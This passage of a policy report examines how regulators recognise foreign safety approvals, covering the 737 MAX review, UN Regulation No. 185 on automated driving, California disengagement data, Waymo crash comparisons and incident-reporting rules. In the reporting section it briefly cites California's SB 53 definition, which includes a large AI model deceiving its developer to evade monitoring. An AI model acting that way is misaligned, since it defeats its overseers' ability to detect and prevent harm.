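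The FAA had followed its procedure for updated aircraft, which concentrates on the changed parts and the parts they affect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that this procedure did not adequately cover the combined effect of many changes. It also warned that in complex systems, meeting every regulation "does not necessarily ensure safety".

Before EASA approved the aircraft, it used its power to check and noticed one related problem. In some unusual conditions, the electric switches might not be enough to adjust the tail, so the pilots would have to turn a wheel by hand. EASA accepted this because it expected training to explain it, but it did not control that training.

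### How the European review changed the terms of return

After the crashes, EASA stopped relying on the FAA for this aircraft. It told the FAA in 2019 that it would approve all of Boeing's design changes itself and carry out a wider review of the flight controls. It also required that investigators understand the accidents well enough and that pilots receive adequate training. In September 2020 its own pilots flew the modified aircraft in Canada.

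The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020. EASA waited until 27 January 2021 and set slightly different terms. It lets crews disconnect the stall warning that shakes the control column if it goes off falsely, so that it doesn't distract them. It also temporarily banned the aircraft from some high-precision landings.

Under European pressure, Boeing agreed to develop an additional check on the sensors that had given MCAS false readings. In December 2022 the US Congress required the existing fleet to have this check and a way to silence false warnings, with a deadline tied to the approval of a later version of the aircraft. The European review therefore changed the aircraft for American passengers as well. EASA also said it would examine future American designs more closely.

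### Keeping the power to check

China could ground the 737 MAX within a day without first showing that the aircraft broke a rule, which the 1958 Agreement on vehicles normally requires a country to do. EASA could keep the aircraft grounded after the FAA was satisfied, ask for more evidence and set its own conditions. An authority that relies on a foreign approval but keeps these powers can correct the granting authority's mistakes itself, whereas under automatic recognition it usually has to wait for the granting authority to do so.

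A government can use its power to reject foreign approvals for reasons other than safety. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the Boeing 737 MAX until January 2023, more than two years after the FAA cleared it to fly again, during a long trade dispute with the United States. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of that delay was due to caution. An authority that keeps out a product approved elsewhere should have to publish its reasons and say what evidence would lead it to admit the product.

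EASA could use its power because it had test pilots, engineers and access to Boeing's documents. A small country may have none of these, in which case it can in practice only choose which large authority to follow. Sharing reviewers with its neighbours would give it more real control than a clause reserving the final decision for itself.

Even EASA, which had its full powers in 2017, did not use them on MCAS. When a company brings driving software or a diagnostic program from abroad, the receiving authority should ask which parts the granting authority examined itself and which it left to the developer. It should look closely at anything that changed late in development. It should also examine a few functions that everyone involved considers routine, because MCAS would have been considered routine in 2017.

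## The UN regulation on automated driving and the portable safety case

On 24 June 2026 WP.29, the UN forum behind the 1958 Agreement, adopted the first worldwide rules for self-driving vehicles. Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States support them, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The rules consist of two texts built on the same technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under the 1958 Agreement, so the countries that apply it will have to recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 involves no approvals because it falls under the 1998 Agreement.

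Both texts cover systems that do the whole driving task. Some drive on motorways and then ask the person at the wheel to take over, while others have nobody at the wheel. WP.29 also amended about 90 older regulations so that authorities can apply them to vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

### What the manufacturer must supply

Most vehicle rules contain a test with a pass mark. In the basic test under the UN rule on car brakes, for example, a car travelling at 100 km/h must stop within 70 metres. Any competent laboratory will measure roughly the same distance, so a foreign authority needs little more than the result.

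Regulation No. 185 works differently. Meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) show how Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained it to WP.29 in March. The drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, describes what a manufacturer has to provide:

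- **Safety management system:** the company's procedures for controlling risk from development until after the vehicles are on the road, with regular internal and external audits.
- **Operational design domain (ODD):** a description of where the system may drive, including geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users.
- **Safety case:** claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk.
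- **Tests:** results from simulation, test tracks and public roads.
- **Data storage:** a recorder whose safety data investigators can retrieve in a standard format.
- **In-service monitoring:** a process for investigating safety-relevant events, reporting them to the authorities and learning from them.

The manufacturer must also show that its simulations are credible, which means establishing how well they match reality and where they stop doing so. A billion simulated kilometres are weak evidence if the simulated cyclists never wobble or the simulated cameras never get dirty. The authority reviews the manufacturer's evidence and can ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests.

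The rules for driving itself are mostly qualitative. One provides that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", and another requires the system to detect and respond to relevant objects. Neither sets a maximum crash rate or a minimum detection distance. The general standard is that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, calls this an outcome-focused approach.

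Competent and careful drivers may not be equally safe everywhere. If those in country A crash twice as often on a given type of road as those in country B, a system that only just matches the drivers in A would crash twice as often as the drivers in B, even if it drove equally well in both countries. A British proposal for official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they apply the benchmark and account for such national differences. They could compare the system with a model of a reference driver or with a description of good driving behaviour, and the guidance would not favour either approach in advance. This flexibility is sensible while nobody knows which approach works best, but it means that two approved systems may have met different standards.

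### When the rules take effect

Under the United Nations notice, Regulation No. 185 will enter into force when the objection period closes at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object. The treaty had 60 parties in March, so at least 13 of them would have to object. UN News expected the new rules to enter into force in about a month, which cannot be right for this Regulation.

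No authority can grant an approval under the Regulation before then, so there is no record yet of how well recognition works for automated driving.

The global regulation needed only the vote in June. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country that decides it can't adopt the text into national law must notify WP.29 in writing and give the reason.

WP.29 is also preparing a guidance document to help authorities and manufacturers apply both texts consistently. A draft summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) covers how to define an ODD, how to structure a safety case, the authority's own confirmatory tests and event reporting. It adds no obligations. WP.29 is due to vote on the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so an authority could grant the first approval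 before WP.29's members agree on how to read the rules.

### What a receiving authority must accept

A receiving authority must accept an approval under Regulation No. 185, but it may ask for the information behind the decision. That information is a short test report for a brake, but for a driverless car it could be a safety case of thousands of pages, which only specialists can judge.

The Regulation does not ensure that the receiving authority has such specialists. In January 2026 Switzerland's representative asked whether the draft's provisions on approval authorities' competencies also applied to receiving authorities. Britain's representative answered that they applied only to granting authorities, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This spares small countries the cost of hiring experts for every approval they recognise, but a country without experts gains little from its right to see the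 safety case.

The ODD and national traffic law both limit what a receiving authority can recognise. If the approved ODD consists of German motorways, the approval is no evidence that the car can handle a French village, and the system should not switch itself on there. The system must also obey traffic law, which differs from country to country. A receiving authority should first check whether the approved ODD includes its own roads and whether anyone assessed the system against its own traffic rules.

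The answer may be unclear. A list of drafting problems that Britain submitted in October 2026 includes "area of operation" among the undefined terms (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)). In December 2025, SAE, an engineering standards body, had proposed clarifying what a manufacturer must do to its safety case when that area changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* (2025).

The definition matters because the granting authority normally decides whether a change to an approved product needs new tests. If a manufacturer with a German approval added France to its ODD, German officials would presumably have to judge whether the car obeys French traffic law. They could consult their French colleagues, and a good procedure would require it.

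WP.29's experts have discussed such a procedure for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane and are covered by an older UN regulation. Under a proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the manufacturer would provide an assessment of traffic rules and a summary of tests for each territory where the system can be active. The granting authority would notify the receiving authorities at least 30 days before approval, so they could review the material and use the treaty's dispute procedure if necessary. The carmakers' and parts suppliers' associations oppose compulsory notice but would support sharing documents and a list of the territories where the system complies.

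There is also a precedent in the cyber security regulation. At least 14 days before an authority first approves a manufacturer's vehicles under that regulation, it must upload information for the other authorities, who can comment (GlobalAutoRegs). Thirty days is a short time to read a safety case, but it is long enough for a Dutch official to notice that the car has not been tested near trams. The carmakers' alternative would leave the receiving authorities dependent on the manufacturer's list.

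Governments and carmakers exchanged proposals on recognition for more than a year before the text was settled. Britain submitted a paper on information sharing, peer review and mutual recognition in October 2024. OICA, the international carmakers' association, proposed its own concept for mutual recognition of approvals on 30 October 2025, and Britain proposed changes to the draft text on recognition four weeks later (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)). By May 2026 the workshops handling the administrative provisions reported that these needed no further discussion, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *GRVA workshops on ADS status report*.

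The subject came up again within five months, when the European Commission proposed in October to harmonise the audits of safety management systems and the mutual recognition of the resulting certificates. The proposal may be taken up in a second phase of drafting, planned for 2026 to 2028, whose first meeting is due in The Hague in December. A separate workshop on applying the two texts, co-chaired by Canada, France and Japan, first met on 15 October (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)). Receiving authorities that want advance notice of approvals should ask for it now, before manufacturers build their plans around the present rules.

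### A worked example: trams and priority rules

Suppose country A approves a robotaxi for a city with no trams, where signs or signals control every junction. The operator then wants to use it in Amsterdam. At an unmarked Dutch junction, drivers give way to traffic from the right, but a tram has priority from either side. Where tram passengers step out into the road, drivers must let them cross. The safety case covers none of this because none of it occurs in the approved operational design domain.

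The approval in A may still be perfectly sound. The Dutch authority therefore couldn't complain that the vehicle breaks the Regulation, which is what the treaty's procedure for faulty products requires. It would have to argue that the approval does not extend to Amsterdam. Much of the file would still be useful:

| Part of the file | What carries over | What needs new work |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Audit of how the company finds hazards and controls changes | Procedures of the local operator, if it is a different company |
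| Safety case | Arguments about braking, sensor faults and stopping safely after a failure | Claims about trams, priority from the right and passengers in the road |
| Simulation | Models of the car and its sensors | Models of trams and local road users, checked against local recordings |
| Track tests | Emergency braking and pedestrians stepping out | Trams approaching from both sides |
| Road tests | Results for situations common to both cities | Supervised driving in Amsterdam |
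| Data storage | The recorder and its data format | A check that Dutch investigators can read the data |
| In-service monitoring | The company's process and any warnings from A | Dutch contacts and definitions of traffic offences |

A tram can't swerve and takes much longer to stop than a car, so a system designed to rely on other vehicles making room for it could pull out at the wrong moment. The company has to recheck how the system recognises trams, predicts their movement and decides when to go, not just add a line about trams to the software's list of rules.

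The local road test need not take long. To show with 95% confidence that the car fails to give way in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters with a tram, the company needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure (by the 3 / r rule). Ten cars that each meet 30 trams a day, with a safety driver on board, would reach that number in ten days. The test would supply direct evidence for a claim that the original file lacks, though it would not measure how often the car kills someone.

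The table assumes that engineers can train the car to handle trams without changing how it does everything else. That is plausible if separate pieces of software detect objects, predict their movements and plan the route, but much less so for an end-to-end system, in which a single AI model does the entire driving task. In a paper submitted to the UN drafting group in October 2026, Japan noted that end-to-end systems are cheaper to deploy because they depend less on detailed maps. It also noted that their decisions are hard to explain or reproduce and that the causes of an accident are hard to trace.

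Retraining an end-to-end system on Dutch trams might also change how it treats pedestrians at an ordinary crossing, so the Dutch authority should ask the company to repeat a good sample of A's tests on the new version. If the company also installs that version in A, A's authority has the same reason to want those tests repeated.

A safety case may also have to move between vehicles. Britain and its approval authority have suggested approving a driving system separately from the car, as authorities already do with tyres and lamps. A supplier could then go through one independent audit and sell the system to several carmakers. Their paper lists difficulties, including suppliers who withhold information and uncertainty over who is legally responsible. A receiving authority would face another difficulty, because the same software may brake too late in a heavier vehicle, or its sensors may detect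 less from a lower roof.

### How governments plan to use the rules

The EU already has its own rules for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) and amended in March 2026. Under these rules, member states may still regulate how the vehicles circulate and how safely they operate. A Dutch approval can therefore open the whole EU market to a vehicle without obliging Munich to allow a taxi service. The EU can make a UN regulation compulsory or offer it as an alternative to its own rules, according to the European Commission's (2025) proposal on the EU's position at WP.29. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring No. 185 into its approval system soon after adoption.

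Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, expects the UN rules to pave the way for deployment in the UK. A foreign approval under No. 185 could well satisfy the technical rules for the vehicle, but the vehicle would still need British authorisation. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without human control in the places and circumstances in which it is meant to drive. The government's safety principles must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

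This arrangement suits driving software because British officials can rely on foreign findings about the vehicle and examine its behaviour on British roads themselves. It could also cause disputes. If officials demanded new tests of the emergency braking before authorising the vehicle, the manufacturer could reasonably object that they were using authorisation to retest a vehicle that was already approved.

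Japan belongs to the 1958 Agreement and helped lead the drafting. According to Inside Global Tech, it is likely to follow the EU in applying the Regulation. Japan wants the second phase to consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements. If they do, an approval granted in 2027 may cover much less than one granted a few years later, so a receiving authority should check which version of the Regulation the system met.

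The United States supported the global regulation but will probably not turn it into law. Federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and a duty to present a convincing argument is neither. Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not adopt the text into its regulations, but expects it to influence American regulators and companies. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and on obeying the laws of several jurisdictions, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. An American company may therefore bring to Europe a safety case that follows the UN format but has not been assessed by any federal official.

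China is writing a national regulation based on the global text, but with additional and more detailed provisions. Its tests of compliance with traffic law show what that detail could look like. Researchers at an institute under the Ministry of Public Security divided driving into 12 core tasks, grouped under safety, operation and interaction, and wrote 398 criteria for checking whether a system obeys the traffic rules. They test systems in simulation, on closed sites and on real roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* (2025) reports that China was using the findings in its pilot of conditionally automated cars, which require a person to be ready to take over.

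A long list of criteria is easier to compare across borders than a general duty to obey the law. A German official could go through the 398 criteria and mark which match German rules, which differ and which are missing. Chinese results would be useful evidence for the criteria that match, such as stopping at a red light. Where the rules differ, a good Chinese result may count against the car. Drivers in China are generally allowed to turn right on red, so a car that has learned to do so would pass in Beijing but usually break the law in Munich.

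The Chinese method requires a system to follow the rules of the country where it operates, so other countries could borrow its structure and fill in their own criteria without contradicting it. European governments could save a good deal of work by publishing lists of these criteria instead of leaving each manufacturer to interpret 27 traffic codes.

### Does a safety case travel better than a test score?

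A test score doesn't include the conditions that produced it. If a robotaxi passes 98 out of 100 track tests in Arizona, an official in Amsterdam can't tell from the score whether any of them involved a tram. A good safety case contains the operational design domain (ODD), the hazards the company considered and the assumptions behind each claim, so the official can see that trams are missing and ask the company to add that analysis.

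But someone still has to judge whether the evidence supports each claim, and competent assessors can disagree. During WP.29's discussions of cyber security in about 2019, a European Commission expert stressed that pass/fail criteria are important, even for audits, where countries recognise each other's approvals (GlobalAutoRegs). Without such criteria, one authority may approve a product that another would refuse, and both will have to admit it. Yet a British review in October 2026 found that some of the requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision on how to assess them.

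The EU's experience suggests that aligning authorities' practice is difficult but manageable. Its authorities all work under Regulation 2022/1426, yet they needed a long interpretation report in 2024 to apply it consistently. According to JRC (2025), the Commission's research centre, an addendum on safety management and remote operation followed in early 2025, and then another on the authority's own tests and the operational design domain (ODD). Authorities in 60 countries will need at least as much help, since the EU's needed three documents despite sharing a law and meeting regularly.

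A safety case can also be persuasive but wrong, like Boeing's outdated safety documents for the 737 MAX. The company that writes it chooses the claims and knows the product far better than any reviewer. Companies can manipulate test scores too, as Volkswagen did, but an outsider can measure the same car again.

A safety case is a very good way to accept foreign data, because an authority that reads it can use what applies and ask for what is missing. But it is a risky basis for recognising a foreign decision, since an authority that recognises the approval without reading the document depends entirely on the first assessor's judgement. The Regulation still requires recognition, so its members need some way to find out how much their judgements differ.

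Common measurements would help, and the Commission has proposed indicators that regulators could track in every country, including the distance a car keeps from the vehicle ahead. In a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, that distance scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The data came from human drivers in the United States, so regulators would first have to check whether the indicator works as well for automated cars on roads elsewhere.

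The members could also test their assessors directly. Two authorities could assess the same safety case without seeing each other's conclusions, then compare the weaknesses they found. If they found largely the same weaknesses, other countries would have good reason to trust either authority's approvals. If each had missed serious problems that the other found, countries should insist on a second assessor before they recognise an approval for driving software.

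## Disengagement counts and crash rates from driverless fleets

A safety case for a driverless taxi usually relies partly on the company's record on public roads. Before a system carries passengers, that record consists mostly of disengagements during test drives. Once the cars run without drivers, the company can compare their crashes with those of human drivers.

### California's disengagement reports

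Since 2014, California has required companies that test automated cars on its public roads, with or without a safety driver, to report their disengagements every year. These companies drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the state Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). That was twice the 4.5 million miles reported for the previous year in the department's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025).

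California's disengagement reports leave out simulation, private roads and testing in other states. They also leave out driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs for commercial service, so a foreign regulator can't use them to judge an established robotaxi fleet. The California DMV says the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

People usually compare companies by miles per disengagement. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog pointed out that the figure for Nuro, which is preparing a robotaxi service with Uber, fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025, and treated this as a sign of unproven technology. That may be right, but testing on different roads could produce the same fall. Suppose a system disengages once every 10,000 miles on motorways and once every 500 miles in cities. If its developer drives 20% of its test miles in cities, it will report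 about 2,080 miles per disengagement. If the developer raises that share to 76%, the figure drops to about 650 with the same software.

Instructions to test drivers matter as much. Suppose the software makes one dangerous error every 20,000 miles, and cautious drivers also take over unnecessarily 19 times in that distance. The company reports 1,000 miles per disengagement. If it tells its drivers to wait longer and they make only three unnecessary takeovers, the figure rises to 5,000. The software is no better, and the drivers now have less time to prevent a crash.

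A company that counted only the dangerous error would report 20,000 miles, and the rule left some room for this. In its press release, the DMV described disengagements as takeovers due to a technology failure or other concern. But in its *Final Statement of Reasons* for changing the rules, it said companies had to report any deactivation, including routine ones.

There is also little reason to expect disengagements to predict crashes well. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that Francesca Favarò and colleagues studied California's crash reports from 2014 to early 2017 and found that in most cases another vehicle had hit the automated car from behind, usually when the automated car was stopped or nearly stopped. A test driver can rarely prevent such a crash by taking over. After collecting disengagement reports for more than a decade, the California DMV dropped them because they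 "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

### What California will count instead

The state adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026 and is phasing them in. Companies must now report system failures, hard braking, miles driven and cases where a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

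A takeover during testing now counts only if it responds to a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably. This removes routine takeovers from the count, but the company still decides which ones were routine. The hard-braking measure leaves less to the company's judgement. In the version the DMV proposed in February, an event counts if the car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second of speed (about 11 km/h), on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more. Engineers in Madrid and Sacramento could apply that definition to the same logs and get the same count. The count would still need interpreting, since hard braking is sometimes the right response and cars need to do it more often in some cities.

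### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the most useful record of driverless crashes, because it publishes its mileage and other American operators don't. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the latest peer-reviewed comparison by its own researchers, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo has since extended the same method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area.

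The method works as follows:

1. Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the federal regulator, whoever was at fault.
2. It takes human crashes from police records in the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding motorways.
3. It reweights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which is a use of the transport formula.
4. For injury crashes, it raises the human figure on the assumption that people fail to report 32% of them to the police.

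| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals treat the human crash rate as exactly known, so they reflect only random variation in Waymo's own crashes.

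The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. These included 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles. Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places.

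This result depends on the researchers' judgement of what people would report. Jang had a language model apply a written rule to similar reports, and it classed about 27% as reportable or possibly reportable. If that higher share applied equally to Waymo's driverless crashes, the reduction would still be large, at about 60%.

### How well the comparison stands up

Streetsblog USA (2026) considers the average human driver far too low a bar. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with average drivers measures their effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. An insurance study that Swiss Re carried out with Waymo over 25.3 million miles partly answers the criticism by using a stricter comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage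 claims and 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features.

To match Waymo across the five areas, the "competent and careful" driver in the British test would need an injury crash rate about 18% of the average driver's. In Los Angeles, where Waymo's advantage is smallest, the figure is 35%. Careful drivers may well be that good in some places, so a British official can't assume that Waymo passes the test.

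Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because nobody is inside to be hurt. Jang found that 28% of the more serious driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of similar crashes involving human drivers. The share was 44% when the driverless car carried a passenger, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo responds that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty. The airbag reply is convincing, because airbag deployments show the same 82% reduction.

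The correction for unreported human crashes matters less than it might seem. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

Streetsblog NYC (2026) objects that streets have not become safer where Waymo operates. Injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and deaths rose from 26 to 27. The article calls the rise in injuries 2.6%, but its own numbers give 0.4%. These totals are weak evidence against Waymo. In the period IIHS studied, people drove about 4,400 miles in the four cities for every driverless Waymo mile, so even a perfect fleet would barely have changed the totals.

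The record excludes motorways, where Waymo has driven limited miles, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Waymo also accepts that it has driven too few miles to compare deaths. Its 271 million miles are close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure applies only to a record with no deaths and a system that doesn't change. Waymo pools miles from every software version, and it drove about a third of them in the first half of 2026.

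For other American operators, the federal crash data are much harder to use. Jang found that Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver in a driverless car, whereas Cruise, a former competitor, entered a remote operator. A foreign official who searched the 2021–2024 records for crashes with no driver would find 455 involving Waymo and one involving any other company. Tow records are misleading too, because operators tow cars that can't resume driving themselves, even after minor damage. Driverless cars seem to have ten times the human share of reversing crashes if every tow counts as a sign of a serious crash, but no such crashes remain if only tows of the other vehicle count.

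### What happened in new cities

Each American city that Waymo enters is a small test of whether its safety record elsewhere carries over. The results look very uneven as percentages.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference, Waymo's figures | Difference, IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
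| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | Not studied |

IIHS's Austin result is mostly noise, because it rests on only about 555,000 Waymo miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Human drivers at the four-city average would have had about two reported crashes over that distance. San Francisco is harder to explain, since Waymo does best there by its own figures but clearly worse than in Phoenix or Los Angeles by IIHS's. The two comparisons count different crashes over different years, and only Waymo reweights the human rate towards the streets it uses. Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent definitions of a reportable crash may be responsible. If San Franciscans report fewer minor crashes than people elsewhere, for example, IIHS's human rate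 would be too low there and Waymo would look worse.

Waymo's injury rate varies much less from city to city than the percentages do. Its highest rate is about 1.7 times its lowest, while the highest human benchmark is 3.4 times the lowest. A regulator who knew only Waymo's combined rate in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, 0.68 injury crashes per million miles, would have predicted about six such crashes in Atlanta and 14 in Austin over the distances Waymo has since driven there. The actual numbers were seven and 11.

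That is good evidence that the system handled new cities, but seven crashes are so few that Atlanta's true rate could be 2.5 times the prediction. Waymo also chose when and where to expand. Both cities have the same federal vehicle rules as the first three, and traffic keeps to the same side of the road.

A European regulator should therefore ask for the crash rate as well as the percentage reduction. Suppose local drivers had only one injury crash per million miles, measured in the same way. If Waymo kept its rate of 0.68, it would have 32% fewer injury crashes per mile than local drivers, and the headline figure of 82% would greatly overstate the benefit there.

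Waymo's crash rate might also change, because many of its remaining crashes depend on how other people drive. Waymo has cut injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions by 96%, but front-to-rear injury crashes by only 48%, and front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of its injury crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes Jang studied, the driverless car was rarely the one that hit the other. In a country where drivers follow more closely, Waymo could have more crashes with the same software.

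Light is another local condition to check. Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding (2024) found that automated vehicles were less likely than human-driven ones to crash in most conditions, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk. Their data combined driverless cars with cars using driver assistance systems, so the figure may not apply to Waymo. An authority in northern Europe, where twilight lasts longer than in Phoenix, still has good reason to ask for results by time of day.

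### When fleets cross borders

Companies entering a new country have generally started with people in the driver's seat. Waymo planned to begin collecting data in Tokyo with human drivers in April 2025, about two years before it planned to offer service there, according to a Reuters report cited in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026). Momenta's trial rides in Munich carry a safety officer. In London, Waymo has to make a safety case for British roads, and the government's pilot scheme does not set a number of American miles that would replace local evidence.

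Spain granted a permit to WeRide, a Chinese robotaxi company, in September 2026. Another European regulator should not count that permit as evidence of safety until it knows whether the permit allows cars to run with no one in the driver's seat, how much WeRide had already driven in Spain, and what Spanish officials concluded from the company's record in other countries.

California has a more explicit rule for driving done elsewhere, though only for lorries. Before a company can test a driverless lorry, it must drive 500,000 miles with a safety driver. Under the California DMV's January draft (2026), up to 400,000 of those miles could come from other jurisdictions if the roads and conditions were comparable. The company would have to supply crash reports and details of system failures and hard braking from those miles. The other 100,000 would have to be driven in the part of California where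 it intended to operate. The law firm Covington (2026) reports that under the final rules a lorry needs 1,000,000 miles in total before commercial driverless service, 200,000 of them in California.

Capping the credit for outside evidence is sensible because it prevents a company from using a huge foreign record to avoid local testing. A company with 50 million miles in Texas gets no more credit than one with 400,000. The 80% share is a judgement, though, and a country whose roads differ more should allow less.

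The January draft gives cars no such credit, but it requires far fewer miles for them. A company must drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then 50,000 without one before it can apply for commercial service. Ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day would finish either stage in 50 days. Changing the service can require more testing, and the draft requires another 25,000 miles before a company expands the conditions under which it tests driverless cars.

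A regulator can't learn much about injuries from 50,000 local miles. Average human drivers would have about 0.2 injury crashes over that distance, and a clean record would show only that the system's rate was below about 60 per million miles, or 16 times the human benchmark. Those miles are useful for studying frequent events, such as hard braking, traffic offences and trouble at unfamiliar junctions. A good foreign record can justify shortening this supervised stage but not skipping it, because a system may drive many miles in America without encountering a local problem such as a tram stop.

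The injury rate has to come from the first driverless service, which should start small. A fleet of 100 cars that each drive 150 miles a day would cover about 5.5 million miles in a year. It would have about four injury crashes if it performed as Waymo has in America, and about 21 if it performed like the average human driver in Waymo's five areas. Before the service begins, the receiving authority could set a limit of nine injury crashes in the year, and stop the fleet from growing if it reaches that limit. A system that matched Waymo's American rate would have about a 1.4% chance of reaching it. Where local drivers crash less often than Americans, the limit should be lower and the trial longer.

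## Incident reports and investigations from abroad

A receiving authority that stops a fleet from growing after nine injury crashes depends on someone reporting all nine. For crashes abroad, it also depends on reporting rules that another government wrote for its own purposes. The absence of a report may mean that nothing went wrong, that nobody had a duty to report an incident, or that the company never found out about it.

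### Who must report what

The largest official record of crashes involving automation comes from an American order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It covers crashes in which the automation was on at any point in the preceding 30 seconds. Companies named in the order must report such a crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving systems, they must also report tow-aways within five days and many minor crashes monthly. Fines can reach $27,874 a day for each violation.

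Under a separate rule in the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened, normally within 15 days. The limit is ten days for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights also count as serious incidents. The rule will have little to cover until the high-risk requirements start to apply in December 2027.

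California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Critical incidents include cases where loss of control over a model injures someone, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

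The OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025 to make reports from different countries comparable. It is a voluntary template with 29 fields and no deadlines. The OECD distinguishes an incident, in which an AI system leads to harm, from a hazard, in which it could plausibly lead to harm.

The same event can therefore be urgent under one set of rules and invisible under another.

| Event | US crash order | EU rule for high-risk AI | SB 53 | OECD terms |
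|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car using driver assistance hits a barrier and needs a tow, with no injury or airbag deployment | No report | No report | No report | Incident |
| A robotaxi does the same | Five days | No report | No report | Incident |
| A face recognition error leads police to arrest the wrong person | No report | Probably 15 days | No report | Incident |
| A very large model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, raising the risk of catastrophe, but nobody is hurt | No report | No report | 15 days | Hazard |

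The European column is empty for both cars because vehicles fall under their own approval rules, including the in-service reporting that UN Regulation No. 185 will require. The first event would have been reportable in the United States until June 2025, when NHTSA stopped treating a tow-away as grounds for reporting a crash involving a driver assistance system. A foreign official who compared reports from 2024 and 2026 might see fewer crashes because of this change, even if the systems were no safer.

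### What the American figures leave out

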